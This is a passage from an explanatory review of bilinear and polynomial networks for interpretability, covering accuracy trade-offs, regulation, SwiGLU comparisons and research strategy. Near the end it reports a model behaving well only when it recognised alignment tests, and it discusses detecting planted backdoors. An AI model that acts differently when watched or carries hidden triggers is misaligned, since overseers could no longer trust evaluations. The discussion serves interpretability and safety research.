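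She objects that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful. If an explanation always matched the model, nobody would need the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. According to Riggs, every interpretability method in current radiology products is of this kind.

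She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The bigger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. In criminal justice, she compares COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm found. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and the rules use only age, sex and number of past offences, but they were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Using more factors also creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

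These examples don't transfer easily to polynomial networks, because they involve tables of data in which each column already means something, such as a person's age. A bank would do better there with three rules than with a large interaction matrix, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, as Rudin notes. Polynomial networks make more sense for images, sensor signals and gene measurements, where a single input means little. Rudin thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but most of her evidence isn't about images.

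One of her medical examples shows the kind of flaw that reading a model's weights might catch. Zech and colleagues found that a network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which describes the machine and not the patient. A model with this flaw could fail at a hospital with different equipment. The eigenvectors revealed a similar flaw in Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier, the stray border pixels.

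Rudin is less hopeful than Riggs about the market. A company that charges for each prediction profits from secrecy, and she sees no obvious business in selling three rules that anyone can copy. The company also doesn't bear the consequences when a wrong score affects someone's prison sentence. A polynomial network would be easier to sell, since a company could keep the weights secret from competitors and show them to a regulator, but the buyer would have to trust the regulator's interpretation of them.

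Rudin therefore suggests two policy rules. The first would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. This would suit Riggs's plan because the rule compares only accuracy, so a readable model that took ten times as long to train would still replace the black box. The second would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable alternatives are. It is weaker, but a regulator could adopt it without waiting for anyone to interpret a large network. Both rules need a definition of "readable", and Rudin says no single definition fits every field.

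### When accuracy matters more

Some medical ethicists think this gets the priorities wrong. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports the philosopher Alex John London's argument that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, he points out, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Because a less accurate model puts patients at risk, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

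Public opinion seems to lean the same way. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to value explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This is a problem for Riggs, whose leading example is medicine.

London's objection applies only if the readable model is less accurate. If ten times the computing closes the accuracy gap, no patient is worse off. If the gap remains because scans are scarce, the objection applies, and the choice depends on how much harm the readable model prevents in other ways.

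Whether a readable model is the better choice depends on how often a black box fails in ways that reading the weights could prevent. Suppose each hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 have cancer. The black box finds 90% of the cancers and the readable model finds 88%, so the readable model misses 10 more. But at some hospitals the scanners differ and the black box finds only 80%, while the readable model still finds 88% because engineers found and removed the corresponding flaw. There the black box misses 40 more. The readable model finds more cancers overall if the scanners differ in this way at more than one hospital in five. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, and the calculation assumes that reading the weights would reveal the flaw.

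Hatherley and colleagues give a different reply to London. They argue that an accurate output helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly, and that doctors tend to reject advice from systems they find opaque, even when the advice is good. Some doctors also want a tool that points to a suspicious area for them to judge, and then understanding the tool may matter more than its accuracy. They conclude that the more accurate model isn't always better for patients, but not that hospitals should ban black boxes.

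The argument is about what doctors understand, which is different from what polynomial networks offer. An engineer might learn a lot from a list of eigenvectors, but a radiologist would need someone to explain it.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's main document on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It treats transparency as making important information available and understandable to users, and it acknowledges that many models are opaque. It recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs and outputs, how AI serves the device's purpose and who will use it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) interprets the draft to mean that people beyond the end user should understand a device's architecture and logic. The reference to "logic" comes closest to requiring an explanation, but a company could probably satisfy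 it by describing the model's design.

The draft takes its definition of validation from existing device rules, which call for objective evidence that a device consistently does what its intended use requires. A company can provide that evidence by testing an opaque model. The draft's recommendations aren't binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the agency had made finalising them a priority for its 2027 fiscal year.

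For generative AI, the agency is considering an approach that depends even less on looking inside the model. A discussion paper that FDA (2026) announced in August suggests assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the agency may accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper isn't policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses, and it doesn't cover a small image classifier. But it shows the agency leaning towards benchmarks and clinical monitoring when it can't test every input, which is where an explanation from the weights would be most useful.

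One American policy does reward readable reasoning. The FDA relaxes its oversight of software that advises doctors if they can independently review the analysis behind the advice, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. In January 2026 the agency extended this leniency to some tools that give a single recommendation, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. This easier path to market is a commercial incentive that Riggs doesn't mention. However, the explanation has to make sense to a doctor. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes software that analyses medical images, so the image networks in Riggs's argument can't benefit.

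European law requires somewhat more. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring and safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, which covers some of the banking and power-grid uses Riggs has in mind. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by many such systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Neither article requires anyone to explain the weights. Rudin had made a similar complaint about the EU's earlier data protection law, which she read as requiring an explanation but not clearly an accurate one.

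The EU has also postponed these duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The delay gives companies that sell readable models longer to prepare, but it also gives their customers less reason to buy one now.

### Bilinear models of single cells

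The blog post *Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis* applies bilinear layers to a real scientific problem, analyzing gene activity in individual cells. The first model learned to identify cell types in the developing mouse pancreas. It had one bilinear layer with 10,000 genes as inputs and 128 hidden units, for a total of about 2.6 million parameters, roughly a quarter of the low end of Riggs's range. It trained on an ordinary processor.

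The model was about 90% accurate on cells held back from training, although it overfitted somewhat. It classified only about 40% of delta cells correctly, often confusing them with a less mature type. Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the labels, which people assigned.

Each cell type has its own interaction matrix, with a row and a column for every gene, and its eigenvectors give lists of genes that together push the prediction up or down. For beta cells, which make insulin, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector clearly separated beta cells from the others. The post reports that its genes include known beta cell markers. The result for alpha cells is less convincing. The post defines them by high activity of the genes Gcg and Arx, but neither is among the ten leading genes at either end of the eigenvector it shows.

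A second experiment trained the model to predict which of four drugs a lung cancer cell had received, and how much. For Nutlin, a drug that activates the protective protein p53, the leading genes included MDM2 and CDKN1A, which p53 is known to switch on. Including many genes made overfitting worse, but including very few left too little biology to interpret. More computing wouldn't solve this problem, because the model had too few cells to train on.

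The post's algebra mistakenly multiplies the output weights into L and R separately before taking their product, which is like replacing ab + cd with (a + c)(b + d). A matrix built that way would have at most two nonzero eigenvalues, but the post shows three informative eigenvectors for one drug, so the code presumably does the calculation correctly. The author calls the results exploratory and describes the gene lists as hypotheses that need laboratory tests.

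Biology may be a better first use than medical decisions because even a partial and sometimes wrong reading is useful there. A scientist looking for signs of dementia can test a suggested gene in the laboratory and discard it if it fails. A hospital that relies on a reading to rule out dangerous errors has no such check. However, the single-cell models haven't yet been shown to find more than simpler methods do, and the post doesn't report how a standard network performed on the same data.

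### The product that doesn't exist yet

Riggs's argument depends on a completely interpretable model of useful size, which he admits he can't produce yet. The networks that researchers have read most fully have a single layer, so they are much simpler than a typical medical image network.

A narrow task may make a network's weights easier to read, since a model that only looks for tumours has fewer concepts to represent than one trained on the whole web. Encouragingly, the three-layer network that recognised house numbers needed only a handful of directions between its layers. But a small network can still compute something complicated, and no one has shown how the difficulty of reading a polynomial network depends on its task.

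A convincing demonstration would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train a polynomial network of 10 million parameters on chest X-rays from one hospital, predict from its weights where it will fail at a second hospital, and then test those predictions there. If they were right more often than researchers using the usual post-hoc tools, Riggs would have evidence to show a buyer.

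## Do findings from bilinear models hold for standard networks?

Some findings should hold, but hardly anyone has checked. A researcher might hope to carry over a method (reading eigenvectors from the weights), a mechanism (the circuit that flips the sentiment of a sentence after "not") or a general fact about how networks learn (which patterns they pick up first) from a bilinear model to a standard one. The method carries over in part, because half of every SwiGLU layer is a bilinear layer with the same weights. Small image classifiers provide a little evidence about general facts, and there is almost no evidence about mechanisms.

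### Comparing the layers

Let a = l·x and b = r·x be the two weighted sums in a hidden unit. A bilinear unit outputs ab. A SwiGLU unit, which *Prox* (2026) lists as the kind used in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, outputs Swish(a) × b. When a is large and positive, Swish(a) is close to a, so the two units output about the same value. When a is large and negative, Swish(a) is close to 0, so the SwiGLU unit outputs almost nothing, while the bilinear unit can still produce a large output. The table shows both units with b fixed at 2.

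| a | Bilinear unit | SwiGLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10 | −0.07 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.93 |

When a is near zero, the SwiGLU unit's output is about ½ab + ¼a²b. The first term is half the bilinear unit's output, and training can make up the factor of two by doubling the weights in D. The second term shrinks faster than the first as a approaches zero. *ParGLU* (2026) also describes SwiGLU's leading term near zero as a product of two separate weighted sums.

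The closed gate affects which mechanisms can carry over. A bilinear unit gives the same output when a and b both change sign, so it can use one direction for two different patterns. In a digit classifier described in *Weight-based Decomposition*, one eigenvector for the digit 1 contains a stroke with one slant in its positive part and a stroke with another slant in its negative part, and either stroke raises the score for 1. A single SwiGLU unit can't do this, because a gate that is wide open for one pattern is closed for its opposite.

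Riggs thinks bilinear and SwiGLU layers are very similar, and lists properties they share that ReLU layers lack. One is that a hidden unit can store two opposite features. Each unit multiplies its own column of D by a number and adds the result to the output. That number is never negative in a ReLU layer but can have either sign in the other two, so the same column could mean "singular" in one direction and "plural" in the other. Riggs suspects that this suits language, where many concepts exclude each other.

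Bilinear and SwiGLU layers also both lack a global Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. ReLU has one, since moving its input by 1 never moves its output by more than 1. With the bilinear unit x², the change grows with the input, so moving x from 10 to 11 changes the output by 21, and moving it from 100 to 101 changes it by 201. A SwiGLU unit with a = b = x behaves almost identically at these values. Researchers have removed a transformer's normalisation by fine-tuning, but only in models with a single input matrix in each MLP layer, so Riggs concludes that the result may not hold for bilinear or SwiGLU models. In this respect, a bilinear model may be a better guide to current language models than an older design such as GPT-2, which many interpretability researchers still study.

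### Half of every SwiGLU layer is bilinear

An exact formula makes the comparison more precise. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use it to work out how an attacker could recover a layer's weights by choosing its inputs. They split Swish into two parts:

Swish(a) = a/2 + (a/2) tanh(a/2).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and changes sign with its input. Multiplying both parts by b gives

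Swish(a) × b = ½ab + ½ab tanh(a/2).

Replacing the input x by −x changes the sign of both a and b. The first part stays the same and the second changes sign, so averaging the layer's outputs for x and −x leaves only the first part, which is exactly half the output of a bilinear layer with the same L, R and D. For example, if a is 2 and b is 3, the SwiGLU unit outputs 5.28 for x and 0.72 for −x. The average is 3, which is half of 2 × 3. The formula requires a layer without biases (added constants), and all the models that Shi and Fu tested, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, meet that condition.

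A researcher can therefore compute interaction matrices and eigenvectors from the weights of an existing SwiGLU model, without retraining it, and get an exact description of the bilinear half of each MLP layer for every input. How useful this is depends on how much the other half contributes to the output. For a single unit and a pair of opposite inputs, the bilinear half accounts for 99% of the squared output when a is ±0.2, 82% when it is ±1 and 52% when it is ±4, so the description is less complete for stronger inputs.

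Trained models seem to use both ranges. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) measured how often the gates in two small SwiGLU language models received an input above 0.88, where the gate lets through at least 71% of its input. This happened 2.7% of the time in a model with 9 million parameters and 5.0% of the time in one with 30 million, but these cases supplied 49% and 55% of the hidden units' total squared output. An analysis of the bilinear half would be least complete for these strongest activations.

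### Attention is less similar

Riggs expects bigger differences in attention than in the MLP layers, because bilinear attention spreads its weight over more positions. Suppose one position has a score of 10 and another a score of 2. Softmax gives the first about 3,000 times the weight of the second. Bilinear attention multiplies the scores from two tables, so if both tables contain these scores, the weights are 100 and 4, a ratio of 25.

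Some mechanisms depend on picking out a single earlier token, such as the head in OpenAI's weight-sparse model that finds an opening quotation mark. To do this, a bilinear head would have to drive the scores of all other positions close to zero, or other heads would have to cancel their contributions. Bilinear attention also allows negative weights, which let a head subtract information directly. An attention circuit found in a tensor transformer may depend on such subtraction, and a softmax model would then need a different circuit for the same job.

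In *Tensor Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs also compares the two kinds of attention as measures of similarity between a query and a key. Softmax approximates a Gaussian kernel, which can be used to build any continuous function, while bilinear attention is a more limited polynomial kernel of degree 2. This is another reason to trust findings about bilinear MLP layers more than those about bilinear attention.

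### Fitting a polynomial to a standard network

A researcher can approximate a standard network with a polynomial and analyse that, instead of hoping that a bilinear model resembles the network. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial with the smallest average squared difference from the network's output.

An average requires an assumption about the inputs. Belrose and Rigg assume that they follow a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real data. Among all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian assumes the least about everything else. The calculation then works as follows:

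1. Each hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of the inputs. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian.
2. The best coefficients depend on averages of the unit's output multiplied by one or more inputs, and there can be a huge number of inputs.
3. A theorem in the paper reduces each of these averages to a few averages over the unit's own weighted sum. For ReLU and the similar function GELU, these have exact formulas.

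In the best linear approximation of a ReLU unit, the coefficients are the unit's input weights multiplied by the probability that the unit is on. For example, a unit that is on 30% of the time is approximated by 30% of its weighted sum plus a constant. The quadratic approximation adds an interaction matrix for each output, which researchers can decompose into eigenvectors as they do for a bilinear layer.

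The same theorem covers gated layers such as SwiGLU, but Belrose and Rigg experimented only on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to classify MNIST digits. They chose MNIST because a mixture of Gaussian distributions describes it unusually well. People have difficulty distinguishing real MNIST images from samples of such a mixture.

Even for MNIST, the exact quadratic calculation was too large. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives 307,720 different squares and products, and solving for their coefficients would require a table with about 95 billion entries. The pair instead started with coefficients from the formulas for a simpler case, in which every pixel is an independent standard Gaussian, and then improved them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

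At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on images sampled from the mixture. For one digit, 3, the leading eigenvector changed from noise to a recognisable 3 during training. Pearce and colleagues' bilinear classifiers also produced eigenvectors that looked like digits or parts of digits. That suggests the two kinds of network learn something similar on this task, although nobody seems to have measured how similar the eigenvectors are.

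Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the approximation had found what the network uses. From the linear approximation they calculated ten directions in the space of 784 pixel values, and removed them from every test image, starting with the most important. Removing four cut the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten reduced its accuracy almost to chance, although people could still recognise the digits. The network's accuracy fell at almost the same rate as that of the approximations.

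This is the best evidence so far that polynomial analysis can reveal causes of a standard network's behaviour. It mainly concerns the linear part, since the removed directions came from the linear coefficients. Removing directions from an image can't make its pixel values larger overall, so the experiment didn't test the extreme inputs on which polynomials do worst.

### Why a good fit can fail on rare inputs

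A single ReLU unit is enough to show the problem. Suppose its input x is a standard Gaussian. The best quadratic approximation is about

0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x²,

with an R² of 0.97. The best straight line, 0.40 + 0.50x, reaches only 0.73, so the quadratic seems to capture nearly everything. One can raise R² to 0.99 by allowing terms up to x⁴. The table compares both approximations with the real unit.

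| x | ReLU | Best quadratic | Best polynomial of degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 15.1 | −141 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.1 | −131 |

Both approximations are good between −3 and 3, where about 99.7% of the inputs fall. At −10 the ReLU unit outputs 0, but the quadratic gives 15. The degree-4 polynomial has a much larger error there, even though it has a higher R². R² is an average over typical inputs, and an input of −10 is so rare under the Gaussian assumption that it has practically no effect.

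Real inputs to a layer aren't Gaussian, and an attacker can choose extreme ones. A better fit on typical inputs gives no protection against these. Stacking layers can make the error worse. If a second unit with the same approximation receives the first one's output of 15, it outputs about 54, and a third outputs about 600. All three real ReLU units would output 0.

A fitted polynomial therefore loses the main attraction of weight-based interpretability, an explanation that holds for every input. Its coefficients come from the weights, but its accuracy depends on the inputs the researcher assumed. A researcher who fitted one to a model with a backdoor, assuming inputs like the clean images, would have no reason to trust it on images that contain the trigger. Researchers can still read eigenvectors from standard networks this way, but without a guarantee that the explanation holds for every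 input.

SwiGLU is harder to fit with a quadratic than ReLU in one respect. Take a single unit whose two weighted sums, a and b, are independent standard Gaussians. The best quadratic is about 0.21b + 0.50ab, with an R² of only 0.82. The second term is again half the bilinear unit, and the first replaces the gate with its average value. Adding a cubic term in a²b raises R² above 0.99, but Belrose and Rigg estimate that degree 2 is the highest anyone can feasibly calculate for layers with tens of thousands of inputs. They say that if the best quadratic fits a layer poorly, their method alone can do little to interpret it. A quadratic could fit a whole layer better or worse than a single unit, and they leave transformers to future work.

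### Converting a trained model

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried to turn a standard language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear one by training it a little further. Its developers had already trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens.

They used a version of Swish with an adjustable number β, which multiplies a by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on βa. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Swish, while setting β = 0 fixes the factor at ½, which makes the layer bilinear with its output halved. In Shi and Fu's formula, lowering β from 1 to 0 shrinks the second part, which contains tanh, until only the bilinear part remains.

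One version of the model switched to β = 0 immediately, and another reduced β gradually. Both reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens of fine-tuning. The group compared the converted model with the original, which they also fine-tuned because it had been trained on a different mixture of text.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.559 |
| Original | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
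| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

After 500 million tokens, about 0.02% of the number used to train the original, the bilinear model was 0.06 worse than the fine-tuned original. It was still improving, whereas the original had levelled off. Conversion can therefore produce a bilinear model of moderate size with little training, although the model keeps softmax attention and so isn't a tensor transformer.

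Researchers who want to use a converted model to understand the original need to know whether it still does things the same way, as well as its loss. There is reason to think that much survives, because conversion starts from the original weights, uses a very low learning rate and involves little text compared with the original training. Conversion is unlikely to have rebuilt from scratch the facts and associations that took trillions of tokens to learn.

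Findings about the mechanisms inside the MLP layers are less certain to carry over. Setting β to 0 removes part of each SwiGLU layer's function, and for units with a strong gate input the removed part is as large as what remains. Fine-tuning has to compensate for this loss and may create new mechanisms to do so. The group warns that conversion "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict", and recommends studying models that use the bilinear design for their own sake.

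Nobody appears to have tested how much conversion changes what a model computes. One could start by comparing the MLP layers of the two converted versions, which reached the same loss by different routes. Tensor similarity could do this directly, because those layers are bilinear in both versions. If the layers compute different things, at least one version must have departed from the original. To check a converted model against the original, a researcher could change the same internal feature in each and see whether their predictions shift in the same way, much as OpenAI did with its bridges between sparse and dense models.

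### Redwood's attempt to expand standard networks

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to write standard networks as a series of polynomial-like terms. They never published most of the work, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe what they did and why they gave up in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

Greenblatt studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this task because it accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, whereas many interpretability studies pick behaviours that are easy to explain. He rewrote the models as sums of terms of different orders. A first-order term describes how a single earlier word affects the prediction, so "yesterday" might favour "was". A second-order term corrects this for a pair of words, a third-order term for three, and so on.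 He then read large amounts of web text to see what each term did.

He found many separate heuristics, including some that subtracted from others and one that depended on whether a word had a capital letter. He calls the result "just a huge mess". He couldn't find a short way to write it down, or any way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

Greenblatt later moved to custom "polynomial language models", which made some decompositions easier, and says he got moderately far with them. But the number of terms remained a problem. A passage of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. The team wrote special code to handle the higher-order terms but still found the calculations difficult. Greenblatt also came to doubt that such terms match how models work, and Redwood turned to other research.

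In a comment under his post on tensor transformers, Riggs wrote that, as far as he knew, Redwood hadn't used them, but he had only searched the podcast transcript for "tensor" and "bilinear". The podcast gives few details of the polynomial models. Riggs agreed that Redwood's approach would fail on tensor transformers too, because the number of terms grows too quickly. The layer-by-layer methods of Dooms and colleagues avoid this problem.

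Redwood's experience supports one part of the case for polynomial models, because Greenblatt started with standard networks and switched when his method worked better on polynomial ones. But it also suggests that elementwise nonlinearities aren't the only thing that makes networks hard to interpret. If choosing between "is" and "was" depends on a long list of small heuristics, a polynomial model with similar performance probably has a long list too.

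Greenblatt warns that researchers often find one real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation. Readers could make this mistake with the negation circuit Pearce and colleagues described, since it only partly explains one hand-picked feature. Even if someone found the same circuit in a SwiGLU model, the rest of the feature's behaviour could work differently in the two models. Greenblatt adds that his own results, from small models, may not fully apply to larger ones, though he suspects that greater size mostly doesn't help.

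### Do matched models learn the same circuits?

Researchers could test whether mechanisms carry over by training a bilinear and a SwiGLU model on the same data and comparing their circuits. Nobody seems to have published a reliable comparison of this kind. Pearce and colleagues trained matching models on children's stories, but used the SwiGLU ones only to compare losses.

Ge and colleagues come closest, although neither of their designs is bilinear. They compared SwiGLU with MemGLU, a layer that replaces Swish with a gate that opens for moderate inputs and closes for large ones. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order, and the team ran each comparison from three random starts. The losses differed by about 0.1%. MemGLU was slightly better in all three comparisons at 9 million parameters and slightly worse in all three at 30 million.

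The models differed much more internally. In the larger SwiGLU model, gate inputs above 0.88 supplied 55% of the hidden units' squared output, against 9% in the MemGLU model. The team then changed how the trained SwiGLU model's gates responded to large inputs. Limiting the largest gate values raised its loss of 3.55 by 0.12, and cutting off the response entirely raised it by 0.96. So the SwiGLU model depended on a part of the gate that the MemGLU model did not need to perform equally well.

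Matching losses therefore don't show that two models work the same way, which limits what we can infer from the good performance of bilinear MLP layers. A bilinear gate never closes, which is a bigger change than the one Ge and colleagues made, so it would be surprising if bilinear models used their hidden units in the same way as standard networks. The experiment is weaker evidence about circuits, because Ge and colleagues measured how much the models used their gates and didn't trace what any unit was for. Two models could use their gates differently and still combine the same features.

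A comparison would also need a baseline, because even two networks of the same design don't learn identical things. The leading eigenvectors of bilinear digit classifiers change little with a new random start, but more with the model's width. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, their similarity between classifiers of width 30 and width 300 was only 0.5 to 0.6, although they still looked alike when drawn as images. If a bilinear and a SwiGLU model differed by about that much, the cause might be ordinary variation in training. Features that both kinds of model share across several random starts and sizes would be better evidence that a mechanism comes from the data rather than the type of layer.

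Some mechanisms probably come from the data. In a one-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg looked for the combinations of words that most strongly predict a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. Any model that predicts these stories well has to learn that a quotation often follows "she said,". A SwiGLU model would presumably learn the rule too, but might spread it over its layers differently.

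### General facts about learning

Findings about learning are more likely to carry over to standard networks because they depend less on individual units. Belrose and Rigg used their approximations to test whether networks learn simple patterns before more complex ones. They saved copies of the ReLU digit classifier during training and measured how well a linear and a quadratic function could approximate each copy.

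Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear approximation got steadily worse while the quadratic one stayed almost as good. They interpret this as a stage in which the network starts to use pairs of pixels. A bilinear layer can compute this kind of pattern, so it could plausibly go through the same stage. The results are less clear for the first few hundred steps. Both approximations improved when they measured unexplained variance, as if the network were becoming simpler, but this improvement disappeared when they compared the predicted probabilities of the digits instead.

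A study of a single bilinear layer could not reveal later stages of learning, because the layer can only capture interactions between pairs of inputs. A ReLU layer can capture higher-order patterns, and the few per cent of variance that the quadratic leaves unexplained shows that this one did. Deeper bilinear models could capture them too, but by stacking layers, and possibly at a different point in training.

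Mathematical results about what a network can compute carry over more reliably. Two SwiGLU units can reproduce one bilinear unit exactly, because

Swish(a) × b + Swish(−a) × (−b) = ab.

Two SwiGLU units with opposite gates can together reproduce one bilinear unit, so if a bilinear MLP layer can provably perform some task, a SwiGLU layer with twice as many hidden units can perform it too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a bilinear layer can't switch off for half of its inputs as a SwiGLU unit does. A proof that bilinear layers can't do something therefore doesn't show that SwiGLU layers can't do it. Proofs about what a network can compute also don't establish what training will find. To learn that, researchers would have to train both kinds of model and compare them.

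## Are small bilinear models a good place to do interpretability research?

Small bilinear models are a good place to test interpretability tools, because researchers can check a tool's results against the weights. But the behaviour that most worries safety researchers tends to appear in large models that carry out long tasks, so small models are a poor place to look for it. How much time the field should spend on small bilinear models depends on what interpretability can achieve and how soon powerful AI arrives, and researchers disagree about both.

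### The case for the easier network

Riggs argues that people who already study models with fewer than a billion parameters should use tensor transformers, which resemble current models and let researchers apply linear algebra to the whole network. Some of these people prove theorems about networks. Others use singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of its loss, or computational mechanics, which studies how a network represents beliefs about its input. Few of them plan to deploy the models they study, so losing a few per cent of efficiency hardly matters to them.

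Riggs also thinks that switching to tensor transformers would help researchers see why they are stuck. A researcher who can't explain how a standard network does a task may blame the elementwise nonlinearities. Tensor transformers have none, so a researcher who still fails must be missing an idea, such as the right definition of a feature. Riggs says he is in this position with his language task, but he would rather be confused about an object that is easy to analyse.

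Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that polynomial models might perform worse than standard ones, which would leave developers no reason to adopt them at scale. They would still want to use the models as test beds, because the models are complicated enough to be interesting but simple enough to analyze algebraically.

A good test bed lets researchers find out when they are wrong. Suppose someone claims that part of a network computes x₁², but has checked this only on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. If the part really computes x₁x₂, every output will match the claim. In a bilinear layer, the researcher can compare the claim with the weights instead, which would expose the mistake because the tensor similarity of x₁² and x₁x₂ is 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think such mistakes are a real danger, since a simplified copy can reproduce a network's activity almost perfectly while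 using heuristics that the network doesn't use.

Neither argument needs bilinear and SwiGLU models to learn the same circuits. Riggs relies mainly on negative results. If a definition of "feature" fails on the easier network, researchers can drop it without knowing what a standard network contains. The argument from Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues requires only that the tools carry over. A tool that reliably finds the structure in polynomial networks may be worth trying on a standard network, even if the structure there is quite different.

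Riggs assumes that any idea that works on a standard network would also work on a polynomial one, because the polynomial network is easier in every way that matters. There may be exceptions. When softmax concentrates attention on a few tokens, a researcher can sometimes guess what an attention head does by looking at those tokens. That works less well with bilinear attention, whose weights are more spread out, so the same researcher might fail on a tensor transformer without being confused about anything deep. The test-bed argument assumes that tools that do well on polynomial networks also tend to do well on standard ones, but nobody appears to have measured this.

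### Convenient problems and missing behaviour

Researchers may choose questions because the mathematics makes them easy to answer. They can calculate eigenvectors and similarities in polynomial networks, so they may publish many of both without getting closer to explaining anything important. Nanda (2025), who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, warns in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is easy to do interpretability research that makes no real progress. In the year before he wrote it, his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

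His remedy is the proxy task, an objective test that researchers can pass only if they have made progress on the real goal. Examples include working out the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one, and predicting which change to a prompt will stop some unwanted behaviour. Researchers could set tasks like these with polynomial models. The backdoor experiment was partly such a task, since researchers detected the change but did not recover the trigger from the weights. Finding the trigger in a deeper network, with no clean copy for comparison, would be clearly useful.

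Size is a separate problem from architecture. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. When a team at Anthropic found and subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. A model of 500 million parameters trained only to predict web text probably has nothing comparable to find. Nanda adds that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning.

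Riggs can reply that a small SwiGLU model has the same limitation, and he is addressing people who have already chosen to work on small models. The objection is stronger against anyone who would leave work on frontier models to study small polynomial ones. Researchers can also plant some kinds of bad behaviour in a small model, as in the backdoor experiment, although a planted behaviour may be simpler than one that emerges by itself.

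The variants in *Tensor Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant* also did badly at the smallest sizes, around that of GPT-2 small, where interpretability researchers do a lot of their work. Until someone shows that better settings close the gap with standard models, a researcher who switches to one of these variants at that size may be studying a different model that also performs worse.

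Success on the easy case is also weaker evidence than failure. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of proposed methods work on standard networks, that 25% work on polynomial networks, and that every method in the 5% is also in the 25%. Testing on polynomial networks would then rule out three quarters of the methods with little effort, since any method that fails there also fails on standard networks. But a method that passes would have only a 20% chance of working on standard networks.

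Researchers could narrow the gap by restoring the nonlinearity in steps. With the adjustable Swish from the TinyLlama conversion, a team could train small models at several values of β between 0 (bilinear) and 1 (SwiGLU) and see how quickly a tool's accuracy falls. The experiment would take little compute, and a tool that failed at β = 0.1 would not be worth scaling up.

### Tools that leave the architecture alone

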